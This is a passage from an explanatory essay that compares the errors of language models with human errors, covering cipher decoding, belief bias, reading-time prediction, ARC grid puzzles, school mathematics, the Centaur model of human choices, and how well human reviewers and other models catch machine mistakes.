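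The effect also appears in tasks other than ciphers. GPT-4 scored 97% at reversing a list of words when the result was a likely sentence, and 53% when it was an unlikely one. The frequency of the task also matters. Rot-13 is common in online forums, where people use it to hide spoilers, and GPT-4 decoded it much better than a shift of two, which is no more complicated. With a shift of 12, it decoded a sentence about something that wasn't planned from the beginning as a warning about the apocalypse. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, found similar effects of probability across five models and 11 tasks.

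McCoy and colleagues suggest that someone who can decode one rot-13 message should be able to decode any other, as well as messages that use a different shift. They base this on how the procedure works, not on tests of people, who may also make more mistakes with gibberish. People rely on expectation when they read quickly, which is why they overlook typing errors, but few would decode half a message and invent the rest without noticing.

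In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested GPT-4 on single words encoded with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. Working step by step helped but left many errors. When the steps used numbers instead of letters, GPT-4 became nearly perfect, so the arithmetic of shifting was not the source of its errors.

### Reasoning models and later retests

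OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early model trained specifically to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that it decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. It did much better than GPT-4, but the gap between likely and unlikely sentences was similar. It also used more reasoning tokens on unlikely sentences, which suggests that they were harder for it even when it got them right. A rare shift of 12 lowered its accuracy only when the sentence was also less likely.

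All these results are now outdated as measurements of what models can do. The most useful later test is *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026), which tests models on encoding and decoding messages in shift ciphers and Morse code. The similarity score in the table is 1 for a perfect answer and falls with each character that would have to change.

| Model | Entirely correct | Similarity to the right answer | Tokens used |
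|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25% | 0.50 | 554 |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 0.96 | 10,103 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 0.96 | 14,971 |

GPT-5 still got most messages wrong, but usually by only a few characters. Even if each character has an independent 99% chance of being right, a 100-character message comes out perfect only 37% of the time. The newer models' errors look more like a person's copying slips than like GPT-4's invented sentences.

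Hou and colleagues did not compare likely and unlikely sentences, so their results can't show whether GPT-5 still leans towards plausible text. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) offers a hint about weaker reasoning models, which decoded better with its automatically written instructions. Across the models it tested, the gains were larger for uncommon shifts, where the models had more room to improve.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) isolated the preference for certain shifts by giving small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters and asking which shift had produced them. Random letters contain no evidence about the shift, so all 26 possible answers, including no shift, are equally good. Yet each model favoured some shifts over others, and the preferred shifts differed between models. Small current models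 therefore still have the bias. It is not known whether the strongest models of late 2026 have it, but testing them on McCoy and colleagues' original sentences would be a simple way to find out.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Some language-model errors resemble human ones. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that models tend to guess familiar place names when asked about exotic ones, much as people say the first thing that comes to mind. Models also change their answers when a question is reworded, as people do in opinion polls.

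The best-studied resemblance is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is true. Consider "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers." Many people accept this, although the conclusion does not follow. The flaw is obvious in "All fish need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are fish", which has the same form. In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) measured how often people accepted each kind of argument:

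| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 71% | 10% |

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) gave such arguments to language models and found the same bias. In an expanded 2024 version, they also found that the models' confidence was related to how long people took to answer.

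The resemblance was weaker on the Wason selection task, in which the solver chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Both people and models did better when the rule described a realistic situation than when it was abstract. But people did much worse than the large models overall and made different mistakes.

### Whether text teaches the errors

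Models might have learned belief bias from people, since human writing contains many bad arguments for true conclusions. But the error may also come from the task itself. A reasoner who is unsure whether a conclusion follows will do better on average by considering whether it is true, as long as sound arguments lead to true conclusions more often than unsound ones do. The same trade-off appears in the cipher experiments, where models that are uncertain about the procedure rely more on what was likely beforehand. Models probably did not learn the cipher errors by imitation, since hardly anyone publishes wrongly decoded ciphers.

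*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) found evidence for and against the idea that language models copy human reasoning errors. Within Google's PaLM 2 family, larger models reasoned more logically than smaller ones, and more logically than people. This counts against simple copying, because better copies of human reasoning should have made more of the human errors. But even the largest models were influenced by the order of an argument's terms, which is logically irrelevant and also affects people. That effect is harder to explain by beliefs about the conclusion, and Eisape and colleagues think that models often mimic biases in their training data.

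Language models probably learn the beliefs behind belief bias from human text, and these beliefs affect their judgments because their reasoning is uncertain. Researchers could test this by training a model on artificial text that contains only valid arguments but repeats some conclusions far more often than others. If the model then accepted invalid arguments for the common conclusions, it could not have learned the error from human examples.

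### Reading times and the cost of predicting too well

Some researchers want language models to share human limits, so that they can serve as models of how people read. People slow down at unexpected words, and the usual measure of how unexpected a word is comes from a language model:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the earlier words)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in 1,000 has about 10 bits. Researchers then check how much surprisal improves a prediction of reading times that already accounts for each word's length and frequency.

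Language models that predict text better can match human reading times less well. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, Oh and Schuler (2023) found that the fit worsened steadily with size in two families of models. Larger models underpredicted how much readers slow down, particularly at names, probably because they had learned so many word sequences that they could predict rare names that still surprised human readers. In a second 2023 study, Oh and Schuler found that most models matched reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and that the match then worsened. The most accurate image networks show a similar decline in how well they predict the activity of monkey neurons.

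Two billion tokens is little by commercial standards but much more than a child hears. In *Large GPT-like Models are Bad Babies*, Steuer, Mosbach and Klakow (2023) trained models of several sizes on the BabyLM text, a child-sized dataset. The larger models did better on tests of grammar and language understanding, but the second-smallest predicted reading times best, so restricting the data did not remove the conflict between ability and resemblance to people.

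As described earlier, deleting distant words from a model's memory improved its match with human reading, while gradually fading memory worsened it. In the fading-memory study, the usual explanations for why better models fit reading times worse did not account for the result. Deleting distant words also makes a model less capable, since a model that keeps only the last few words can't use anything it read a paragraph ago.

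Limiting a model's use of memory more tightly can give it a difficulty that people have. Transformers have many attention heads, components that look up earlier words in parallel. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference in Human Sentence Processing* (Timkey and Linzen, 2023) describes a model with only one head. Like people, it had trouble when an earlier word resembled the one it needed. This kind of confusion leads people to say "the key to the cabinets are missing".

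Surprisal is much worse at explaining what happens when people misread a whole sentence. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell". The sentence means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell. *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) reports reading times from 2,000 people for several kinds of misleading sentence. Surprisal from two language models of different designs greatly underestimated how much people slowed down and did not correctly predict which kinds of sentence were hardest. People may commit to one reading and then have to rebuild it, which takes longer than processing an unlikely word.

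Reading times also measure hesitation, and a reader can hesitate and still understand. Comprehension questions measure errors more directly. After reading "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", people often say that Anna dressed the baby, although the sentence means that she dressed herself. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and many language models about sentences like this. Both did poorly on some of the same structures, and some models' results correlated strongly with people's. These were general-purpose models with no deliberate limit on memory or data, so a model does not need human-like limits to misread some of the sentences that people misread. Testing memory-limited and child-scale models on the same questions, and calculating their kappa with individual readers, would show whether those limits make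 the errors more like people's.

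## Grid puzzles: where human and machine reasoning errors converge

In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles François Chollet published in 2019, each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell. Wrong answers can therefore reveal more about how the solver went wrong than they would in a multiple-choice test, where whoever set the test wrote all the options.

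In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used these open answers to compare the errors of people and language models. Their human data, called H-ARC, contain more than 1,700 people's answers to 800 puzzles, with up to three attempts at each puzzle.

In one puzzle, each grid contains several shapes, and the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red. That rule works for the first two examples, where the least common shape is on the right, but fails on the third. Such mistakes seem typical of people. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) also reports that human errors on ARC puzzles often stem from a plausible guess about the rule.

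### Rebuilding a wrong answer as a program

Nobody could work out by hand the rules behind thousands of wrong answers, so LeGris and colleagues automated the search. They started from a short program that solves each puzzle, built from 160 simple functions such as rotating a grid or finding the least common colour. A person had already written such programs for 400 of the puzzles, and a language model wrote most of the rest. The search then had four steps:

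1. The researchers removed probable slips, such as large grids with only one or two wrong cells, along with blank answers and copies of a grid already on the screen. This left 7,402 wrong human attempts.
2. They gave Google's Gemini the puzzle, the correct program and one wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines of the program so that it would produce that answer. They collected 15 proposals per wrong answer, with limits of two, four or eight changed lines.
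3. They ran every changed program and kept only those that reproduced the wrong answer, allowing up to two different cells on larger grids.
4. They deleted any lines that no longer affected the result.

For the puzzle with the odd shape, a successful edit replaces "least common" with "rightmost". Gemini can suggest any explanation, but the third step rules out those that don't produce the grid that the person drew.

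The surviving programs reproduced 49% of the wrong human attempts. For comparison, the researchers tried all of the roughly 16 million possible single-line changes to the 400 human-written programs. These changes reproduced 26% of the wrong attempts on these puzzles, compared with 52% for Gemini's edits. Many human errors therefore differ from the correct rule by a few changes rather than one.

The machine errors came from two language models that reason in writing before they answer, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-120B at high, medium and low effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons. Each model, at each setting, tried 400 of the puzzles ten times. The programs reproduced 51% to 63% of the machine errors.

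### Too simple, and based on the wrong feature

The rebuilt rules tend to be simpler than the correct ones. In one puzzle, the solver should test eight rotations and reflections of a pattern to find the one that fits the cells around it. Some people instead flipped the pattern in one fixed way, and the program for that answer omits 14 lines of the original.

Part of this shortening comes from the method, which can replace or delete lines but cannot add any. To measure how much, LeGris and colleagues ran the same search on correct answers. Those programs were 5.2% shorter than the originals, while the programs for human errors were 19.1% shorter, a difference of 13.9 percentage points. The table gives this difference for each solver. The last column gives the share of rebuilt errors whose rule fits some but not all of the examples.

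| Solver | Accuracy | Extra shortening (points) | Rule fits only some examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 14.7 | 33.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 15.3 | 33.0% |
| People | 59.9% | 13.9 | 22.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 21.1 | 19.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 24.5 | 14.7% |

People fall within the models' range on partial fits and just outside it on shortening. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people and models both settle for a rule that seems good enough instead of searching for one that explains everything. The three rows for GPT-OSS-120B are the best evidence for this, because they differ only in effort. With less effort, the model also fails on easier puzzles, which could distort the comparison, but the trend was the same on a fixed set of puzzles.

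The last column also shows that the "good enough" explanation does not fit about three quarters of the rebuilt human errors, because they follow a rule that gets every example wrong. The examples stay on the screen throughout, so either these people never checked their rule against them or the program does not match the rule they had in mind.

When a person's rule fitted only some of the examples, it fitted the first ones more often than the last ones (41% against 17% on the puzzles with human-written programs). People may form a rule from the first examples and stop checking too early. Or the designers may have put the simpler examples first, so that a rule that ignores a later complication would still fit the early ones. GPT-OSS-120B's rules also fitted the first examples more often, at every effort level, when all its errors are counted. The second explanation would predict this, but Qwen3.5-27B's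 rules showed almost no such difference.

The most common error, for people and for every model, was to perform the right operation but make it depend on the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity. This accounts for 45.2% of the rebuilt human errors and 63.7% of Qwen3.5-27B's errors on a smaller, shared set of puzzles. Across all of Qwen3.5-27B's errors, the share is 61.0%. Among the models, the share rises with accuracy. The weaker settings produced more errors that fitted no category, so better models make errors that are easier to interpret.

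### The same kind of error on different puzzles

Two solvers can make the same kinds of error without failing on the same puzzles. Suppose each fails on 20 puzzles out of 100, with none in common, and half of each solver's errors come from using the wrong feature. Their errors look identical when sorted by type. But they agree on only 60 puzzles, fewer than the 68 expected by chance, so their error consistency is (0.60 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or −0.25.

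People and models are somewhere between this case and full agreement. LeGris and colleagues ranked the 400 puzzles by how often each solver succeeded and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the puzzles have the same order of difficulty for both solvers, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Pair | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|
| People and a model | 0.30 to 0.34 |
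| Two models or effort settings | 0.49 to 0.82 |

The pattern resembles the one for distorted photographs, where networks agreed with one another more than with people. But three of the four machine solvers here are the same network at different effort levels, which should raise the agreement between them. The gap might also shrink if the correlations were measured against a ceiling set by how well people agree with one another. And people saw coloured pictures while the models received rows of numbers, which may make some puzzles harder for one group than the other, however each reasons.

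The errors also differ slightly in their details. The researchers trained classifiers to tell human from machine errors using only the functions that each rebuilt program had gained or lost. They scored each classifier by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen machine error as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human error. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

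When the classifiers compared human and machine errors on the same puzzle, they ranked about two pairs in three correctly (AUC 0.65 to 0.69, with all machine errors pooled). Machine errors more often contained added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, while human errors more often skipped a single step of drawing or colouring. For the two most accurate settings, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, the AUC was 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably above chance.

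Accurate models give the classifier fewer errors to learn from, so its failure to separate people from the strongest models doesn't establish that better models make more humanlike errors. It had 197 rebuilt errors from Qwen3.5-27B and 991 from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. One version of Gemini had rebuilt the human errors on these puzzles and another version the machine errors, so the classifier could also have picked up differences between the two versions. That effect can't be large, however, or the classifier would have separated people from the strongest models too.

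### How much the programs can show

These comparisons leave out about half of the errors, and the missing half may differ from the rest. Since the edits cannot add lines, the method will tend to miss rules that are more complicated than the correct one, and it will also miss answers that followed no rule. If people and models differ mainly in those errors, comparing only the rebuilt half will make them look more similar than they are.

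The classifier results, and the closest comparisons of error types, use only the 56 puzzles on which people and each of the four machine solvers made at least one rebuilt error. People made 144 distinct errors on these puzzles, and Qwen3.5-27B made 112. Puzzles that a model with 81% accuracy gets wrong are also unlikely to be typical.

A program that reproduces an answer may not be the rule that produced it. The researchers found a median of two programs for each human error, and these can suggest different mistakes. To test how accurately they sorted errors into types, they created 148 errors of known type and put them through the whole procedure. It returned the right type for at most 76% of them. Most of the misclassified errors had a second program that produced the same grid in a different way.

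The leading models of late 2026 solve nearly all of these puzzles, so they make too few errors to study in this way. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) points out that a high score doesn't establish that a model solves the puzzles as people do, and examines the rules that models and people use to reach their answers.

### Mistakes in school mathematics

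Machine errors look less human in work on mathematics. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, collected 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems. They then had language models write the same number of answers as if they were students. Expert graders marked both sets.

The researchers converted each faulty passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped passages with similar numbers into clusters. They measured how tight the clusters were with the silhouette score:

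silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a passage's average distance from the others in its own cluster, and b is its average distance from the nearest other cluster. The score averaged 0.52 for machine errors and 0.33 for human ones. A machine error was therefore roughly twice as far from the nearest other cluster as from its own, and a human error was roughly one and a half times as far. The models repeated the same few mistakes, while the students' mistakes were more varied.

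The sampling probably exaggerates this. Sixteen students answered each problem, but only seven models did, so each model supplied two or three answers. Most of the models were also small and old, and several belonged to the Qwen family. When Mao and colleagues left out the Qwen models, the machine score fell from 0.52 to 0.42. A fairer test would use one answer from each of 16 unrelated models.

Even so, the result fits the ARC data better than it first appears, because a model can share people's most common kind of error and still make a narrower range of errors. About 22% of the rebuilt human errors on ARC fitted none of the named categories, compared with 10% of Qwen3.5-27B's. The weakest ARC solver is an exception, since a third of its errors fitted no category.

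Mao and colleagues also had four stronger models grade the answers. Gemini 3 Pro's grades were off by two or more points on 28.7% of the students' answers but only 12.8% of the machine answers. A second human grader, who marked 50 of the students' answers, never differed from the first by that much. The researchers suggest that the models have trouble grading the students' answers because human reasoning is less predictable to them.

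The paper's examples point to another cause, which is disagreement about marking rather than failure to understand an unfamiliar error. One student made an algebra mistake and carried it through the rest of the solution. The expert gave the solution 2 points out of 14. Gemini noticed the mistake but still gave 11, because it credited the later steps for following correctly from the wrong formula.

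Human errors on grid puzzles are also hard for models to spot. *PotARCin* (2026) had models judge whether proposed answers to ARC-style puzzles were right, and the models generally accepted wrong answers from people more often than other wrong answers. Those other answers were mostly artificial, such as correct grids with altered colours. The result therefore shows that human errors are subtle, but not that they are more alien to a model than another model's errors would be.

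### A model trained on human choices

The models so far were trained to give correct answers, and any human-like errors were a by-product. Centaur was instead trained to predict people's actual choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They continued Llama's training on text versions of 160 psychology experiments, which included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The loss, again a negative logarithm, depended only on the probability the model gave to each person's choice. Those choices include mistakes, so the training rewards Centaur for predicting errors as well as correct answers.

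On people it had not seen before, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur typically gave a person's choice a probability of about 64%, while the specialised models gave it about 57%. Centaur outperformed the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments that were not in Centaur's training data, including one on logical reasoning.

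In these tests Centaur receives everything a person has done so far and predicts only the next choice. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why predicting one choice at a time can be too easy. Suppose a person chooses one slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying and switches to another for the next 50. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong only once after the first trial, even though it would never switch machines if it played by itself.

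They therefore let Centaur make its own choices, and its behaviour became much less human. In a task like the one above, it adapted only weakly after the payouts changed, and in some runs not at all. Plain Llama adapted more like the simulated learner used for comparison. In a card-sorting test that was not part of its training, Centaur had to discover an unstated rule and notice when it changed. People sometimes cling to the old rule or lose track of the right one, and Centaur made both errors far more often.

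Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur act alone, with better results. In a task where people choose between an uncertain option and a better-known one, it earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar degree. But Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur did not show the effect the task was designed to reveal, which is more exploration when more choices are left, so a similar total reward does not mean that the model behaved as people do.

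Centaur also lacks some human limits. In tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, it recalled up to 256 digits and could be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond, according to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025). Other language models have the same superhuman memory for digits, and training on human choices evidently did not remove it. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that a model without such basic constraints will behave implausibly as soon as an experiment changes, and that even accurate prediction would not explain human thinking.

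### Prediction without the instructions

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition* (2025) tested what Centaur relies on by removing information from the four tasks where it had predicted people's choices best. When the researchers deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, Centaur still predicted human choices better than the specialised models in all four tasks. When only the list of earlier choices remained, it did so in two.

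A model that followed the instructions would have answered "J". Centaur seems to rely partly on a shortcut, using patterns in people's choices such as how often they repeat or alternate. But its predictions were worse in every altered version than with the original text, so it does use some information about the task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) likewise concludes that its results are hard to explain by shortcuts alone. It also reports that a model with 0.6 billion weights can match a 70-billion-weight version on new participants, though larger models still do better on new experiments.

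Part of the dispute is over what Centaur is doing. Like any language model, it predicts text, and *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that it only completes a story about someone taking part in an experiment, without taking part itself. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. However, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted human brain scans better after the training than before. This is weak evidence that Centaur thinks as people do, since image networks can also predict brain activity well while making quite different errors from people.

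The storytelling objection proves less than the tests do. A good enough story about a person sorting cards would contain the right number of mistakes, whatever produced it, but Centaur's contains too many. Those extra mistakes are the more serious failing for a researcher who wants to try out an experiment before recruiting people. Marcel Binz accepts part of the point. He told BBC Science Focus, in *This ‘digital brain’ could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, that there are "no guarantees" in new experiments and that users have to check each case. His team plans to add human-like processes, including specific types of memory and forgetting.

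## People checking machine work: when different errors help and when they harm

Organisations that use an AI system often rely on a person to catch its mistakes. That person has to decide which outputs to examine and then notice which are wrong. Human-like errors make it easier to choose what to examine, because people have long experience of guessing where others go wrong. But a reviewer is also likely to overlook a mistake they would have made themselves.

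### Safeguards built for human mistakes

Schneier and Sanders argue that our safeguards were designed for human mistakes and work poorly for machine ones. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. Such precautions work because human errors follow patterns. People make more errors when they are tired, tend to make them near the limits of their knowledge, and often admit when they don't know something. A student who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and may well admit to not understanding calculus.

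In their view, language models give no such warnings. A model might be as likely to make a calculus mistake as to say that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds equally confident either way. If so, a reviewer who checks some of a model's answers learns little about the rest.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical text-editing tasks. They rated each question by how many people would be expected to fail it. The models failed more often on the questions that people find hard, so the claim that the errors are spread so evenly is too strong.

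However, users needed to check answers at almost every level of difficulty. GPT-4 outperformed its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and still made mistakes on some of the easiest. A model that can add two 50-digit numbers may still get 3913 plus 92 wrong.

The evidence on confidence supports Schneier and Sanders better. Early models often gave no usable answer to a hard question, while later ones gave a plausible wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that developers had usually trained the later models not to hedge. In a separate experiment, people checking the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could tell were difficult. They were reliable only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer is simple. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise reports that fluent wording and citations can hide factual errors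 from people assessing a model's answers.

Most participants were not experts. The newest models date from 2023, so the error rates are well out of date. Checking may stay difficult, though, because mistakes don't become easier to recognise as they become rarer.

### Guessing where a model will fail

People decide what to use a model for by generalising from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how this can make a better model do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and people correctly use it for nothing else. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. People who see it solve the harder problems may trust it with all their mathematics. The second model would then make more mistakes in use, even though it is at least as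 good as the first on every question.

To measure these generalisations, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 responses covering 79 kinds of task and trained a small language model to predict how people's beliefs would change. They then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual performance of eight models.

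Let b be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer a question correctly. The score for that question is b when the answer is right and α × (1 − b) when it is wrong. The researchers divide the total score by the highest possible total. A larger α means that wrong answers do more harm, and a sensible person would use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α). The table gives the scores for three of the models at thresholds of 50% (α = 1) and 99% (α = 99).

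| Model | 50% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when mistakes did little harm and worst when they did a lot of harm. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence. But the differences in the last column are very small, and they are based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on predicted beliefs.

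The size of those scores is more informative than their order. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means that people would have rated those wrong answers a little over 60% likely to be right. This was true of all eight models, so seeing one answer hardly helped people anticipate failures. Someone who has used a model for months may do better, but this survey could not detect that.

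Human performance is also uneven. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* reports that changing one word in an everyday reasoning problem can cause errors in both people and language models. People may tolerate human unevenness more easily simply because they are more familiar with it.

### The cost of uneven reliability

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains why an average score can understate a user's risk. Gans imagines a bridge on which the gaps between pylons alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The pylons are tasks the model has mastered, and the gaps are tasks where it has to infer its answer from the nearest pylons. The average gap is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long gaps, so the average gap they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate 6 metres would be wrong to rely on the 5-metre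 average.

In the full model, the mastered tasks are scattered at random and the right answers vary unpredictably between them. The average gap is then 1 divided by the density of mastered tasks, while the gap around a typical task is twice as long. That doubles the expected squared error compared with what the average gap would suggest. Someone who cannot tell good answers from bad should use the tool only if:

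tolerable squared error ≥ 1 / (3 × density of mastered tasks)

Making a model larger raises the density and shortens all the gaps, but the long gaps stay just as long relative to the average. Benchmark scores can therefore rise while the remaining failures still surprise people.

Knowing where the gaps are can be very valuable. When the two sides of the inequality are equal, a user gains nothing from using the tool blindly. By Gans's formulas, the same user would get about a third of the value of a perfect tool if they could see how reliable each answer was and ignore the unreliable ones.

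This is a theoretical argument, with no measurements of real users. It assumes that people's tasks are spread evenly over the bridge, but people often ask common questions, which training data cover well, so their experience may be better than the average gap suggests. The warning applies most to users with unusual problems, such as a lawyer with a novel case.

### A reviewer with different weaknesses

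So far, the argument favours machines that fail where people expect. The opposite argument starts from what happens once a reviewer looks at a case. Suppose a machine is wrong on 5% of cases and a reviewer, working alone, would be wrong on 20%. If p and q are these error rates and r is the correlation between the errors, then:

share of cases both get wrong = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

| How the errors are related | Both wrong | Machine errors the reviewer could catch | Machine right, reviewer wrong |
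|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 80% | 19% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 3.6% | 28% | 16.4% |
| Reviewer misses every machine error | 5% | None | 15% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, yet the share of machine errors they could catch ranges from 80% to 0%. Even a modest overlap between the reviewer's errors and the machine's causes much of this loss. In the middle row, kappa would be about 0.23, less than the average between two people on the composites of shape and texture.

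Different errors do not guarantee a good result, however, because someone has to settle the disagreements. In the first row, the machine and the reviewer disagree on 23% of cases, and the machine is right on 19 of those 23 percentage points. A reviewer who always overrules the machine would raise the final error rate from 5% to 20%. Review achieves the potential gain only if the reviewer can recognise a right answer or knows when to accept the machine's.

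### Doctors and models

Medical diagnosis is a good test because researchers have compared doctors and language models on the same cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,133 written descriptions of patients, for which doctors had supplied 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. Five language models from around 2024 each listed their five most probable diagnoses for the same patients. The researchers combined the lists, giving more weight to diagnoses near the top and to more accurate sources.

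Doctors and models together did better than either alone. Adding one of the better models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor.

The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual doctors named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, often in first place. If their misses were unrelated to the models', they would have named it in about 51% of those cases, their rate across all cases. The published percentages imply a correlation of about 0.3 between doctors' misses and the models', the same as in the middle row of the table. Combining doctors and models still worked because both missed so many diagnoses and a list of five has room for suggestions from both.

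In this study, a formula combined the independent opinions of doctors and models, so nobody had to decide which opinion to believe. The results are much worse when people do have to decide. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 74 studies in which people worked with an AI system's output. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the machine, and to fall short when the machine was better. The worked example suggests why, since the better the machine is, the more often a person who overrules it will be wrong.

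In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that these experiments gave people too little chance to learn. Participants typically did about 30 trials in a single session and never found out which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies included conditions with such feedback. The table shows how much better or worse people and AI performed together than the better of the two did alone, in standard deviations.

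| Condition | Combination compared with the better member |
|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.17 |
| With feedback | +0.12 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 |
| AI explanations with feedback | +0.30 |

Only the third figure is clearly different from zero. None of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so another difference between them may explain the pattern. Still, it is plausible that explanations mislead people who never learn whether the answer was right. Reviewers in real jobs often lack this feedback too, or get it months later.

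### When nobody knows how good the machine is

A reviewer also does not yet know how accurate a new model is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a reviewer can be sure of gaining from the model's predictions. If the reviewer knows only that the model is at least somewhat informative, a cautious strategy is guaranteed to help when the two sets of errors are unrelated or negatively correlated. A negative correlation means that the model tends to guess too low when the reviewer guesses too high. If the errors are positively correlated, a gain is certain only when the model is accurate enough, or the reviewer inaccurate enough, to make up for the overlap.

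Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5's forecasts with people's. The correlation between the model's errors and people's was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on questions about the results of social science experiments. When the researchers told the model to reason against the obvious answer, the correlations fell to 0.50 and −0.34. Most other prompts made little difference.

The correlation of 0.96 probably exaggerates how far people and GPT-5 share mistakes. For yes-or-no events, a forecaster who always says 50% and another who always says 60% will have perfectly correlated errors, because each one's error depends only on the outcome. The figure for social science experiments may be a better guide. There, the contrarian prompt allowed a small improvement, about 6% in squared error, over the best use of human forecasts alone.

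As machines become more accurate, they may need reviewers whose errors differ more from their own. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a limit on how correlated members' errors can be if a team that combines answers according to each member's confidence is to outperform its members. If both members are right 80% of the time, the correlation must be below 0.8. The limit falls towards zero as both approach perfect accuracy.

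### Models that check other models

People cannot read everything that language models now produce, so developers increasingly use one model to check another. This helps only if the models fail on different things, and choosing models from different developers does not reliably ensure that.

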